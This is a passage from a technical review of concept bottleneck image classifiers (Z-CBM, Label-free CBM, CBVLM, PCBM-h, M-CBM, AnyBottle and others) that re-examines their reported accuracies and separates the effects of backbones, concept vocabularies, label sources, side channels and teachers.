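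Two of the printed averages don't match the results for the individual datasets. LaBo's twelve results average 75.71, not 74.04, which reduces Z-CBM's lead over it in the labelled comparison from 4.3 points to 2.6. Z-CBM's results average 54.52, not 54.28. Its figure for food photographs, 82.44, may be a misprint, because the four smaller concept banks all score between 78 and 79.3 on that dataset, and a value of 79.5 would give the printed average.

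The comparison with CDM has a more serious weakness, because the trained baselines are probably worse than they should be. On ImageNet, Label-free CBM and LaBo score 58.0 and 59.2 per cent, below zero-shot CLIP, which uses no labels. Rao and colleagues report 78.9 per cent for LaBo on CLIP ViT-B/16. That is almost 20 points higher, though the backbone's zero-shot accuracy is only about seven points higher. CDM is also below zero-shot CLIP on SUN397. ImageNet and SUN397 together contribute 1.2 points of Z-CBM's 1.92-point average lead over CDM, and the lead on the other ten datasets averages 0.8 points. The overall lead therefore doesn't establish that Z-CBM has the better concept layer. The finding about how labels affect Z-CBM is much more reliable, since it doesn't depend on how well the other models were tuned.

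#### What the match with the probe means

Z-CBM keeps nearly all of the linear probe's accuracy (78.31 against 78.98 per cent), but this tells us little about its concepts. Let r be the part of the image vector that the phrases fail to rebuild:

r = f(x) − Pc

When the probe receives Pc instead of f(x), the score of class j falls by v_j · r. If r is small, the scores hardly change, most predictions stay the same, and the CBM is about as accurate as the probe. This holds whether or not the phrases describe the photograph.

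Making r small is also easy. The image vector of CLIP ViT-B/32 has 512 numbers, so 512 phrase vectors that point in independent directions can rebuild it exactly, and Z-CBM has 2,048 to choose from. Yamaguchi and colleagues set the penalty so that more than ten per cent of the retrieved phrases kept a non-zero score on a sample of ImageNet images. That is over 200 phrases per image, far more than anyone would read as an explanation. For PCBM-ReD, Gong and colleagues searched for the best number of non-zero concepts per image but started the search even higher, at 650. The image vectors of ViT-L/14 have 768 numbers. Unsurprisingly, the rebuilt vectors match CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy to within 0.04 points.

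The small gain of Z-CBM over zero-shot CLIP needs a different explanation, since an imperfect reconstruction of the image vector should lower accuracy. CLIP's image and text vectors lie in somewhat separate regions of the shared space. A weighted sum of phrase vectors lies closer to the text side, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the rebuilt vectors are about half as far from the class names as the original image vectors. This would help when the class head consists of text vectors. A probe fitted to image vectors does not benefit from the shift, which is consistent with the small loss in the labelled version.

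Yamaguchi and colleagues also deleted and added concepts on the bird dataset. Accuracy fell fastest when they deleted the concepts with the largest scores first. The prediction therefore depends on those phrases, but this follows from the arithmetic and does not require the phrases to fit the bird. They also added true attributes of each bird to the selected phrases and repeated the regression without the lasso penalty. Accuracy rose with the number of added attributes, but extra phrases can help rebuild the image vector whatever they mean. Adding false attributes in the same way would show how much of the improvement depends on the attributes being true.

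### Changing the backbone

Z-CBM is convenient for measuring the effect of the backbone because it has no trained parts to retune. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the untrained version on ImageNet with five vision-language models.

| Backbone | Zero-shot, no concepts (%) | Z-CBM (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 61.88 | 62.70 | +0.82 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.87 | 73.19 | +0.32 |
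| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 77.20 | 77.81 | +0.61 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 79.03 | 78.27 | −0.76 |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 83.85 | 83.40 | −0.45 |

Z-CBM gains 20.7 points from the weakest backbone to the strongest, while the concepts themselves always change accuracy by less than one point. Even the OpenCLIP and DFN versions of ViT-H/14, which have the same size and architecture but different training data, are 5.6 points apart. A table that lists both models as "ViT-H/14" would hide this difference, which is about three times Z-CBM's labelled lead over CDM.

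These five models supply both the image vectors and the text vectors, but in a trained CBM different models can fill the two roles. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) varies them independently with a method called CBM-Suite. A vision-language model scores the training images on concepts from GPT-3, and a concept layer with one non-linear step learns to predict those scores from a separate backbone's features. A linear class head then trains on class labels, with a linear probe as its teacher. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 for four backbones (columns) and four vision-language models (rows).

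| Source of the concept scores | ResNet-50 (%) | DINOv2 (%) | Franca (%) | Perception Encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear probe) | 91.30 | 92.72 | 94.10 | 96.56 |
| CLIP | 89.16 | 92.22 | 93.66 | 95.84 |
| SAIL | 85.56 | 89.28 | 88.40 | 93.56 |
| FLAIR | 87.00 | 89.68 | 90.08 | 93.84 |
| SigLIP | 90.12 | 91.74 | 93.68 | 96.14 |

The choice of backbone changes accuracy by 6.0 to 8.0 points when the vision-language model is fixed. The choice of vision-language model, which supplies the concept scores, has a smaller but still important effect of 2.6 to 5.3 points when the backbone is fixed. On ResNet-50, replacing SAIL with SigLIP raises accuracy by 4.6 points, about as much as replacing ResNet-50 with Franca under CLIP.

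All sixteen combinations use the same training settings, so none received more tuning than another, although the settings may still suit some of them better. Tapli and colleagues did most of their other experiments on ResNet-50, the weakest backbone, so any such advantage would probably favour it and make the measured effect too small. ImageNet-100 is also an easy dataset, which leaves stronger backbones little room to improve accuracy. The linear probes span only 5.3 points on it, whereas the backbones in the previous table span 22 on the full ImageNet.

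On Places365, a harder dataset of scenes, the choice of pretrained models determines whether CBM-Suite ranks above or below Label-free CBM. With ResNet-50 and SAIL, CBM-Suite gets 35.44 per cent, about eight points below the 43.68 that Oikarinen and colleagues published for Label-free CBM. With Perception Encoder and CLIP, its best combination, it gets 54.64, about eleven points above. Tapli and colleagues compare this best result with the Label-free CBM figure, so their comparison reflects progress in image encoders more than in concept layers.

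Changing the backbone can have a smaller effect on models trained on human concept labels. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, a CBM of the original type classified birds with 70.8 per cent accuracy using an Inception backbone and 68.3 per cent using ResNet-18. Concept accuracy was near 95 per cent for both.

<br>

Backbones differ in how much of the image each feature can use, as well as in how strong they are. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested this within a single model template in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. A normal ResNet-50 can use almost the entire photograph when it scores "brown wing", including the head, posture and background. They replaced it with BagNet, a variant in which every feature depends only on a small square patch. They then froze the concept scores and trained a probe to predict the species from them. The probe's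 accuracy fell from 72 per cent with the ResNet-50 to 43 per cent with BagNet.

The lost 29 points came from information spread across the image. Some of it may be legitimate, since a bird's overall shape is visible only in a large patch. But scoring a concept such as "brown wing" should require only the wing. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the concept layer and class head jointly on species labels, the accuracy recoverable from the concept scores rose again, while concept accuracy fell. A strong backbone can therefore raise a CBM's class accuracy by carrying more species information into the concept scores, without making any score a better measure of its concept.

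### Changing the vocabulary

To measure the effect of the concept set, Yamaguchi and colleagues ran untrained Z-CBM on ImageNet with six concept banks, always with CLIP ViT-B/32 as the backbone. The first bank comes from the Label-free CBM code and contains descriptions that GPT-3 wrote for the ImageNet classes. The other five contain noun phrases from image captions.

| Concept bank | Number of concepts | Accuracy (%) |
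|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 descriptions of ImageNet classes | 4,000 | 59.18 |
| Flickr30K captions | 45,000 | 61.52 |
| CC3M captions | 186,000 | 62.38 |
| CC12M captions | 2.58 million | 62.42 |
| YFCC15M captions | 2.20 million | 62.45 |
| All four caption sets | 5.12 million | 62.70 |

Scores vary by 3.5 points across the vocabularies, much less than the effect of the backbone. Going from 4,000 GPT-3 descriptions to 186,000 caption phrases adds 3.2 points, and then making the bank 27 times larger adds only 0.3.

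The first jump may not come from size alone, because the kind of phrase changes too. GPT-3's list describes parts and properties, and Oikarinen and colleagues' filter removes concepts that are too similar to a class name. Yamaguchi and colleagues treat that filter as optional. For a photograph of a West Highland white terrier, Z-CBM's selected phrases include "white wheaten dog", and "maltese dog terrier" with a negative score. The soft-coated wheaten terrier and the Maltese dog are both ImageNet classes. A bank with phrases like these can describe an image partly by naming neighbouring classes, which helps accuracy but explains little. Testing a random sample of 4,000 caption phrases, or a five-million-phrase bank without near-copies of class names, would help separate the effect of size from that of phrase type.

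The experiment also compares the three methods on the same concept list. With the GPT-3 descriptions, Z-CBM scores 59.18 per cent without labels, while Label-free CBM scores 58.00 and CDM 62.52, both with labels. With its full bank, Z-CBM beats CDM by 0.18 points, so changing the vocabulary is enough to reverse their ranking. That ranking is fragile in any case because the baselines' ImageNet scores are low. The vocabulary also explains Z-CBM's lead on an image–text similarity score for its concepts, since it scores lowest of the three on the shared list.

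#### Choosing concepts from the images

Yamaguchi and colleagues collected their phrases without looking at any target task, whereas Gong and colleagues used the target images to determine the concepts of PCBM-ReD.

Like DN-CBM, PCBM-ReD starts with a sparse autoencoder, but trains it on CLIP's vectors for the target images. For each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary, a multimodal language model describes the 20 images that activate the entry most, and a second language model turns the descriptions into candidate phrases. The second model also rates each candidate's relevance to the task from 1 to 10, and Gong and colleagues keep those rated above 6.

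A selection step then builds the final list one phrase at a time. If the columns of P are the text vectors of the phrases chosen so far, the reconstruction error over N sample images is

E(P) = Σᵢ min over βᵢ of ‖f(xᵢ) − Pβᵢ‖²

At each step, the algorithm adds the phrase that lowers E the most and discards any phrase whose vector is a combination of vectors already in the list. Unlike LaBo, it does not use class labels to select phrases.

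Gong and colleagues changed these choices one at a time and measured average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB.

- They replaced the data-driven candidates with concepts written by a language model from class names, and with a core vocabulary from the dictionary WordNet. Both lowered accuracy, even though all three sources went through the same selection step.
- They replaced the selection step with random sampling and with k-means clustering. Both did worse, mostly when the list was short.
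- They varied the length of the list. Accuracy was already reasonable with 50 concepts and nearly stopped rising at 300.
- They used concepts extracted from a different image encoder, and accuracy fell. A good list for one backbone is apparently not the best one for another.
- They replaced the reconstruction scores with plain CLIP similarities between image and concept, and accuracy fell clearly.

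The last result shows that reconstruction scores worked better than CLIP similarities in this training set-up, but not that they contain more information or describe the image better. Both kinds of score come from the same image vector and the same text vectors. If the reconstruction uses all the listed concepts, each kind of score is a linear transformation of the other, so a sufficiently well-fitted linear class head should reach the same accuracy with either. The gap may therefore come from how easily the class head trains. CLIP's similarities to different phrases tend to be close together, which slows training unless they are rescaled.

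All five tests also use accuracy to measure the quality of a concept list, which naturally favours lists chosen to rebuild the image vector. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead gave Z-CBM the GPT-3 lists and measured how many of Label-free CBM's important concepts Z-CBM also selected for the same image. The average overlap was 85 per cent with the lasso, 77 with ordinary linear regression and 59 with plain similarity. The scoring method evidently changes which concepts a user sees. But the overlap is measured against another model, whose choice of concepts may be wrong.

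### Changing the concept labels

Yamaguchi and colleagues used human attribute labels for bird photographs to check the concepts of three models with different levels of supervision. The original CBM, trained on the human concept labels, had a concept accuracy of 71.61 per cent. Z-CBM, which used no labels, had 60.49 per cent, and CDM, which used class labels but no concept labels, had 45.61 per cent. Z-CBM and CDM both used the dataset's 312 attribute names as candidate concepts and ran on CLIP ViT-B/32.

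Human concept labels thus add about 11 points over an untrained method. Surprisingly, CDM comes last despite its training, probably because it learns to select concepts that help identify the species. An attribute that is plainly visible but shared by many species helps little with this, so CDM's training would not reward reporting it. These results suggest that training with class labels can improve class accuracy while lowering concept scores.

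The absolute numbers probably do not measure the share of correct yes-or-no judgements, the usual definition, because Koh and colleagues had reached about 97 per cent on that measure with the same kind of model. CDM and the original CBM differ in much more than their labels, so the 26-point gap between them does not measure the effect of concept labels alone.

Koh and colleagues ran an earlier and cleaner comparison in 2020. They took a standard network trained to predict classes directly from images and fitted linear probes to predict each concept from its layers. They then compared the probes with bottleneck models trained on the same concept labels. The labels affected the network's own weights only in the bottleneck models.

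| Task and measure | Probes on a standard network | Trained bottleneck models |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, concept error | 9.3% | 3.1–3.4% |
| Birds, F1 score | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Knee X-rays, root mean square error | 0.68 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Knee X-rays, correlation with true concept | 0.72 | 0.84 |

They concluded that developers who know which concepts matter should train on them from the start instead of looking for them in a finished network. This seems right for the X-rays. With concept labels, a bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the training data to predict arthritis grades as accurately as a standard model trained on all of it. On birds, the standard network was more accurate, with 17.5 per cent error against 19.9 to 24.3 per cent for the bottleneck models.

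It is less clear how far the result applies to current models. The standard networks of 2020 were trained on far fewer images than CLIP and no captions, and CLIP's features may well contain concepts that those networks discarded. A modern version of the experiment would fit concept probes to a strong frozen backbone and compare them with the same backbone fine-tuned on the concept labels.

The bird results also have a problem that the X-ray results don't. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels by majority vote, while the X-ray labels describe the individual patient. A network that recognises the species can therefore predict the bird labels without detecting any of the concepts. Saralajew and colleagues compared these species-level labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found that they agree on only about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs.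 For example, a branch may hide a wing pattern, or the female may lack the male's colours. Restricting the comparison to annotations marked as certain raises the agreement to only 84 per cent. A model that followed the visible evidence would therefore have an error of about 18 per cent on the species-level labels, compared with 3 per cent for the trained bottlenecks and 9 per cent for the probes.

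Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on only the annotations of individual photographs, without the images, and the best one identified 37.5 per cent of the birds correctly. Species-level labels would allow perfect accuracy in the same test, since every species has its own combination. Part of the gap is noise, because one paid annotator labelled each photograph. Image models may also detect shades that a yes-or-no label misses, so 37.5 per cent isn't a strict ceiling for an honest CBM. Still, two CBMs that both use "human concept labels" can have very different amounts of class information, depending on which version of the labels they were trained on.

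### A training-free method with labelled examples

Training-free models suit medical images because labels from doctors are expensive. *CBVLM* (Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2025) describes a training-free method for skin lesions, chest X-rays and retinal photographs that outperforms trained CBMs in the paper's tests. The method uses a large vision-language model that answers questions in text, which is a different kind of system from CLIP.

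CBVLM works in two stages. First, for each concept, such as a blue-whitish veil over a mole, the model receives the image and a short description of the concept and answers whether it is present. In the second stage, the model receives the list of predicted concepts and chooses a diagnosis. According to Patrício and colleagues' formula, it still has access to the image at this point, so the diagnosis can depend on more than the concepts, unlike in a strict CBM.

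The main results come from prompts that contain labelled examples. For each new image, a retrieval module finds the most similar training images and adds them to the prompt with their true answers. In the first stage, the answer is whether the concept is present. In the second, the examples include both the true concepts and the true diagnosis. Patrício and colleagues tested prompts with zero, one, two and four examples, and their best result on every dataset uses two or four.

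CBVLM is therefore training-free in that it fits no parameters, but it uses more kinds of labels than Label-free CBM, which uses class labels but no human concept labels. It also uses more labels than "four examples" suggests, as Patrício and colleagues acknowledge, because it chooses four separately for each test image from a training set of 346 to 2,582 labelled images, depending on the dataset.

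To see how many of these labels the method needs, they shrank the pool for concept detection. With ten per cent of the images per class, CBVLM still detected concepts better than the trained CBM on three of the four datasets. Going from no examples to the ten-per-cent pool raised balanced accuracy by up to 20 per cent. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy over classes, so that a rare disease counts as much as a common one. This is good evidence that the method can work with few labels, but not that it can work equally well without them.

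The comparison with trained CBMs has other problems. The table shows balanced accuracy for diagnosis.

| Dataset | Classes | Trained CBM (%) | Fine-tuned ViT, no concepts (%) | Best CBVLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt (moles) | 2 | 74.01 | 82.26 | 85.35 |
| SkinCon (skin lesions) | 2 | 49.97 | 80.25 | 85.61 |
| CORDA (chest X-rays) | 2 | 70.75 | 78.03 | 77.68 |
| DDR (retinas) | 5 | 23.62 | 39.09 | 66.65 |

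Random guessing would score 50 per cent with two classes and 20 per cent with five. The trained CBM is at chance on SkinCon and barely above it on DDR, so on these two datasets CBVLM beats a model that has learned almost nothing. CBVLM leads the fine-tuned ViT by 3 points on Derm7pt and 5 on SkinCon, but is slightly behind it on CORDA. On DDR, another trained concept model, CLAT, reaches 78.87 per cent, 12 points above CBVLM, although CBVLM has the higher F1 score.

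CBVLM also had more chances to succeed, because Patrício and colleagues tested twelve vision-language models and report the best one for each dataset, apparently chosen by its results on the test images. The best model is different for almost every dataset. The retrieval module adds another pretrained model, MedImageInsight, which was trained on X-rays, skin images and other medical pictures, whereas the CBM started from a general image network.

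A nearest-neighbour vote would show how much the large model contributes. MedImageInsight would find the same four labelled neighbours, and the diagnosis most of them share would be the prediction. Like CBVLM, this control needs no training, but it uses no concepts. If it performed nearly as well as CBVLM, most of CBVLM's performance could be attributed to the labels and the retrieval. Patrício and colleagues do not include it in their baselines.

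## What added modules contribute

The retrieval step in CBVLM is an auxiliary module, meaning a part other than the backbone, the concept layer and the class head. Most recent CBMs have at least one, so their accuracy figures reflect the combined effect of the module and the concept layer. Running a model with and without the module separates the two effects. Several teams have done this, usually to show that their module helps, and the results also show what kind of help it gives.

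### Paths around the concepts

To build PCBM-h, the hybrid Post-hoc CBM, Yuksekgonul and colleagues first train a plain Post-hoc CBM and freeze it. They then fit the residual predictor, a second linear classifier, to the same features, so that the sum of the two matches the class labels as well as possible:

y = (Wc + b) + (R f(x) + s)

The second step changes only R and s. The table gives accuracy on two sets of small everyday images and on bird images. "Labelled" concepts come from annotated example images, and CLIP concepts come from text vectors.

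| Dataset | Concepts | Ordinary classifier (%) | CBM without residual (%) | CBM with residual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 labelled | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 206 from CLIP | 88.8 | 83.3 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 labelled | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 527 from CLIP | 70.1 | 60.0 | 69.1 |
| CUB | 112 labelled | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |

The residual recovers most of the lost accuracy in every row. This is almost guaranteed, because the concept scores are a linear function of the features, c = A f(x), so the class scores equal (WA + R) f(x) plus a constant. For any linear probe with weights V, setting R = V − WA reproduces the probe exactly, whatever the concepts are. (In practice, a penalty on R and a short training run leave PCBM-h slightly below the probe.) The residual therefore also hides differences between concept sets. On CIFAR-100, the CLIP concepts beat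 the labelled ones by 8.0 points without the residual and by only 1.1 points with it.

Oikarinen and colleagues class the residual as uninterpretable and leave PCBM-h out of their accuracy table. This affects which model comes first. On CIFAR-100, their Label-free CBM gets 65.1 per cent with the same backbone, which is above the plain Post-hoc CBM but below the hybrid's 69.1. Leaving PCBM-h out seems right for a table about bottlenecks, since the hybrid isn't one. (On CUB, the two papers can't be compared at all. They report 61.2 and 76.7 per cent for the ordinary classifier of what both describe as the same ResNet-18.)

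#### How much the path decides

Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked whether the residual overrides the concepts. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the plain and hybrid models disagreed mostly on images where the plain model had low confidence. The researchers concluded that the residual changes predictions only to correct mistakes.

But a residual can also duplicate what the concepts contain without changing any prediction on ordinary images. The duplicate matters when somebody edits the model. In ten tests, the training images of one class all contained an irrelevant object. For example, tables appeared with dogs in the training images and with cats in the test images. Setting the weight of "dog" for tables to zero and rescaling the other weights raised accuracy by an average of 9.3 points in the plain model and 5.8 in the hybrid. The plain model gained more in six of the ten tests. The residual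 doesn't always weaken edits, though. When 30 volunteers chose which CLIP concepts to delete, the average gains were 9.9 points in the plain model and 9.4 in the hybrid.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a general measure. They call any path around the concepts a side channel, replace its output with a value that doesn't depend on the input, and count how often the prediction stays the same:

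SIS = share of inputs with the same prediction with and without the side channel

A score of 100 per cent means the side channel never changes the prediction. With 1,000 test images, the estimate is accurate to within about 4 points at 95 per cent confidence. Debot and Marra give 2 points, but their formula implies 4. They did not test PCBM-h, but its accuracies set an upper limit on a similar score. Removing the residual lowers accuracy by 16 points on CIFAR-100 with labelled concepts, so the residual must change at least 16 per cent of the predictions.

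The five designs that Debot and Marra did test had low scores when trained only for accuracy, even on a task where the model adds two handwritten digits. The concepts in that task are the digits, which determine the answer, and some of the models had a class head flexible enough to compute the sum. The models' reliance on the side channel was therefore partly a result of how they were trained. In another test, a model with a linear class head judged whether a celebrity looked young. Penalizing disagreement between the two modes lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points but moved much of the weight from unnamed side-channel neurons to concepts such as grey hair.

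A side channel helps much more when the concept set is too small. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) added 20 unnamed variables to a CBM and tested it with full and reduced concept lists. The tests included AwA2, a dataset of 50 animal classes.

| Dataset | Concepts | Without residual (%) | With residual (%) | Network without concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
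| AwA2 | 85 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| AwA2, reduced | 9 | 68.4 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| CUB | 112 | 71.3 | 70.9 | 68.6 |
| CUB, reduced | 22 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 64.8 |

Even a linear classifier given the true values of the nine concepts gets only 76.2 per cent on AwA2, so a model that reaches 91.9 per cent must be getting class information from the unnamed variables.

Marcou and colleagues then raised the number of unnamed variables to 500 on the reduced CUB list. Correcting the concepts by hand left class accuracy almost unchanged, although the model predicted the concepts about as well as before. A table of only class accuracy and concept accuracy would not show this failure. They fixed it by adding a training term that penalises class errors made when all concepts are set to their true values. With this term, corrections affected class accuracy about as much in the model with 500 variables as in the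 one with 20.

That repair supports a milder view of side channels than Oikarinen and colleagues take. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes them as a direct route for class information but defends some leakage, because it can raise accuracy while corrections still work. This position is reasonable for users who mainly want to correct a model, but it doesn't help those who want to know why the model chose a class, since the named concepts still leave out part of the reason.

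*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that represents its hidden state as a sum of known concepts, further concepts learned in training, and a residual for whatever is left over. Without the residual, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of a text, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Guessing scores 0.25, so the residual accounted for nearly half of the margin over chance. The developers kept it, partly because they could not tell how the drop in score would grow with the size of the model.

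### Models that label the training images

Label-free CBM gets its concept labels from CLIP, and VLG-CBM gets them from Grounding DINO. These labels still count as supervision, because CLIP learned from captions and Grounding DINO's training data includes boxes that people drew around objects. A concept layer trained on either model's output learns some of the information in those captions or boxes, even if the backbone was never trained on captions.

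*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) uses a much stronger annotator, the multimodal language model GPT-4.1. Its method, M-CBM, first trains a sparse autoencoder on the features of a backbone that already classifies the target images. GPT-4.1 names each dictionary entry from ten images that activate it and ten that don't, then marks the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, shown in grids of 25. M-CBM trains a new concept layer on these marks and a sparse class head on the class labels. Naming and annotation cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

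Researchers can't remove an annotator, because the concept layer would have nothing to learn from, but they can replace it or change what it receives. De Santis and colleagues changed the input in VLG-CBM by making the detector look for every concept in every bird photograph, rather than only those listed under the bird's own species. To keep the comparison fair, they limited the number of concepts a prediction could use, measured as the number needed to cover 95 per cent of the total contribution to a class score.

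With class-specific prompts, VLG-CBM came close to the backbone's accuracy of 76.7 per cent while using only one or two concepts per prediction, even when the concepts were random words. With the same prompts for all classes, it reached 69.1 per cent using five concepts per prediction. De Santis and colleagues explain that a concept marked as present only in images of one class is nearly a copy of the class label. Much of VLG-CBM's accuracy thus came from class labels that reached the concept layer through the annotator. The class-specific prompts do save computing time, since checking every concept in every ImageNet photograph would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

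The contribution of GPT-4.1, M-CBM's annotator, is harder to isolate. At five concepts per prediction, M-CBM gets 73.7 per cent on CUB, 4.6 points more than the repaired VLG-CBM on the same ResNet-18. On skin lesions, the lead is 8.2 points. But M-CBM also takes its concepts from the backbone, while VLG-CBM takes them from a language model given only the class names. VLG-CBM's list for skin lesions included "warm to the touch", which no annotator can see in a photograph. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that both the concepts and the annotator may contribute. Using GPT-4.1 to annotate VLG-CBM's concepts would help separate the two effects.

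### Teachers

A teacher is a second classifier whose outputs serve as training targets. CBM-Suite uses a linear probe on the same backbone. Tapli and colleagues train the class head on a sum of two parts:

loss = α (error on class labels + sparsity penalty on W) + β (distance from the probe's class scores)

The probe was trained on the same images, features and class labels as the CBM, so it adds no new supervision, but it does provide finer targets. For a photograph of a husky, the label gives only the class, whereas the probe's scores also show that the image looks rather like a wolf and not at all like a teapot.

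| Dataset | CBM without teacher (%) | CBM with teacher (%) | Linear probe (%) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 82.27 | 85.47 | 91.30 | 35% |
| Places365 | 33.64 | 35.44 | 47.33 | 13% |

These are averages over ten runs, so the gains are probably real. They may be slightly too large, because when Tapli and colleagues removed the teacher, they kept the settings of the version that had it. The effect is modest compared with that of changing the backbone. CBM-Suite's best model leads Label-free CBM by eleven points on Places365, and the teacher might account for about two of them.

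Tapli and colleagues present the teacher as an alternative to side channels, and it adds no path that bypasses the concepts at test time. They also caution that the distilled models may carry class information outside the declared concepts. The teacher is an unlikely source of this leakage because it affects only the class head, while the concept layer learns separately from a vision-language model's scores. But the teacher can help the class head use any class information already in those scores.

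#### A teacher that chooses the concepts

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, use a teacher to decide which concepts the model gets. They start with a sparse autoencoder of 8,192 entries and a small neural network, the teacher, trained on the same frozen features with class labels. AnyBottle adds one entry at a time. In each round, it fits the teacher's outputs as well as possible with the entries chosen so far, and computes the leftover error D. It then looks for entries that are active in image regions that matter to the teacher's prediction but not yet to the CBM's. Among these candidates, it picks the one that best matches the leftover error:

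score_j = ‖a_jᵀ D‖ / ‖a_j‖

Here a_j lists the activations of entry j over all training images. After the last round, the class head trains on the true labels.

To test the selection, Stammer and colleagues replaced it with random choice. The average gap to the teacher's accuracy across six image datasets grew from 0.4 to 2.1 points, but nearly all of that increase came from one dataset.

| Selection | Skin lesions: concepts | Skin lesions: distance from teacher (points) | Other five datasets: concepts | Other five datasets: distance from teacher (points) |
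|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 447 | −2.2 | 85 | −0.1 |
| Random | 428 | −11.7 | 192 | −0.1 |

On the other five datasets, which show dogs, machines, flowers and other everyday subjects, guided selection doesn't improve accuracy, but it needs fewer than half as many concepts, which is what Stammer and colleagues designed it for. Even the random version depended on the teacher, whose accuracy helped determine when to stop adding concepts.

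They also point out that the teacher's faults carry over to the model. If the teacher relies on the rulers that dermatologists tend to place beside suspicious moles, a concept for rulers will reduce the disagreement with the teacher and may be added to the model.

### Learned dictionaries

DN-CBM's sparse autoencoder turns CLIP's features into units that someone can name, but it doesn't improve accuracy. Removing it leaves a linear probe on CLIP, which is slightly more accurate than DN-CBM on ImageNet.

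That loss of accuracy stays small only if the class head can use many concepts at once. De Santis and colleagues ran DN-CBM with a limit of five concepts per prediction and got 60.2 per cent on ImageNet with CLIP ViT-B/16, compared with the 79.5 per cent that Rao and colleagues report without such a limit. M-CBM got 72.2 per cent at the same limit. Its dictionary was trained on ImageNet features, while DN-CBM's was trained on general web images, which may explain part of M-CBM's lead. The two models also use different backbones.

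AnyBottle provides a cleaner test of how the dictionary's training data affects accuracy. Stammer and colleagues trained one dictionary on general web images, then adjusted a copy for each task so that the teacher would give the same predictions from the rebuilt features as from the originals. On skin lesions, the adjustment reduced the accuracy gap with the teacher from 12.4 points to 2.2. On flowers, accuracy rose from 1.9 points below the teacher to 1.1 points above it. On the other four datasets, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. General web images presumably include far fewer magnified moles than dogs or cars, which may explain why the adjustment helped most on skin lesions.

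The adjustment also adds indirect supervision to the dictionary. The general version is trained without class labels from the task, but the adjusted version learns from a teacher that was trained with them, as does the projection network in U-F²-CBM. The term "unsupervised" is therefore only partly accurate for the adjusted dictionary.

### Solvers and phrase banks at test time

Training-free methods such as SpLiCE and Z-CBM do their extra computation at test time, for each image. At the speed Ozdemir and colleagues measured, Z-CBM would need seven and a half hours to process the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, compared with five minutes for plain CLIP. At the speed Yamaguchi and colleagues report, Z-CBM would need 46 minutes.

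Label-free CBM takes up to 20 hours to train on one graphics card, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, and then needs only two matrix multiplications on top of the backbone. Z-CBM's extra computing time would exceed that training time after between 130,000 and 1.4 million images. The experiments ran on different hardware, so this is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Still, the training-free model takes less computing time overall for a museum that sorts its archive once, and more for a busy app.

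Differences in time per image also confound accuracy comparisons. A competing method given the same time per image could run a much larger backbone, and in tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues, a stronger backbone raised accuracy far more than a larger phrase bank did.

### Why parameter counts miss most of this

Comparing model sizes is one way to check whether an added module has inflated a result. De Santis and colleagues report how many parameters each model uses at test time. The table combines their ImageNet counts with accuracy at five concepts per prediction.

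| Model | Parameters at test time (millions) | Accuracy (%) | Pretrained models used earlier and not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 92.4 | 60.2 | CLIP's text encoder, for names |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet-50 | 54.9 | 46.7 | CLIP's text encoder, for names |
| Label-free CBM, ResNet-50 | 39.4 | 62.2 | GPT-3; CLIP |
| M-CBM, ResNet-50 | 33.6 | 72.2 | GPT-4.1 |

M-CBM has the fewest parameters and the highest accuracy, but its parameter count excludes GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. These figures therefore don't establish that M-CBM is the most economical design. Such counts omit any annotator or teacher used only before test time, even though it affects the weights of the concept layer or class head.

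Parameter counts also understate the effect of some small modules. PCBM-h's residual predictor for CIFAR-100 has about 100,000 weights, under 0.3 per cent of the backbone's 38 million, but it adds 16 points because it gives the class head full access to the features. A lasso solver has no parameters. The vectors in Z-CBM's phrase bank contain about 2.6 billion numbers, thirty times the number of parameters in a ViT-B/16 image encoder, but a parameter count would normally exclude them as stored data. Listing the labels, images and pretrained models used to build each part would be more useful than reporting the total size.

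### When removing a module is unfair

Removing a module can make a method look worse than it is. In PCBM-h, the concept part trains first and alone, so removing the residual leaves a complete Post-hoc CBM. Most side-channel models train both paths together, so their class head is never trained to work without the side channel. If the head fails with the channel off, a class head trained on the concepts alone may still work. *CREAM*, the model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), avoids this problem by randomly dropping the whole side channel during training, so users can switch it off at test time.

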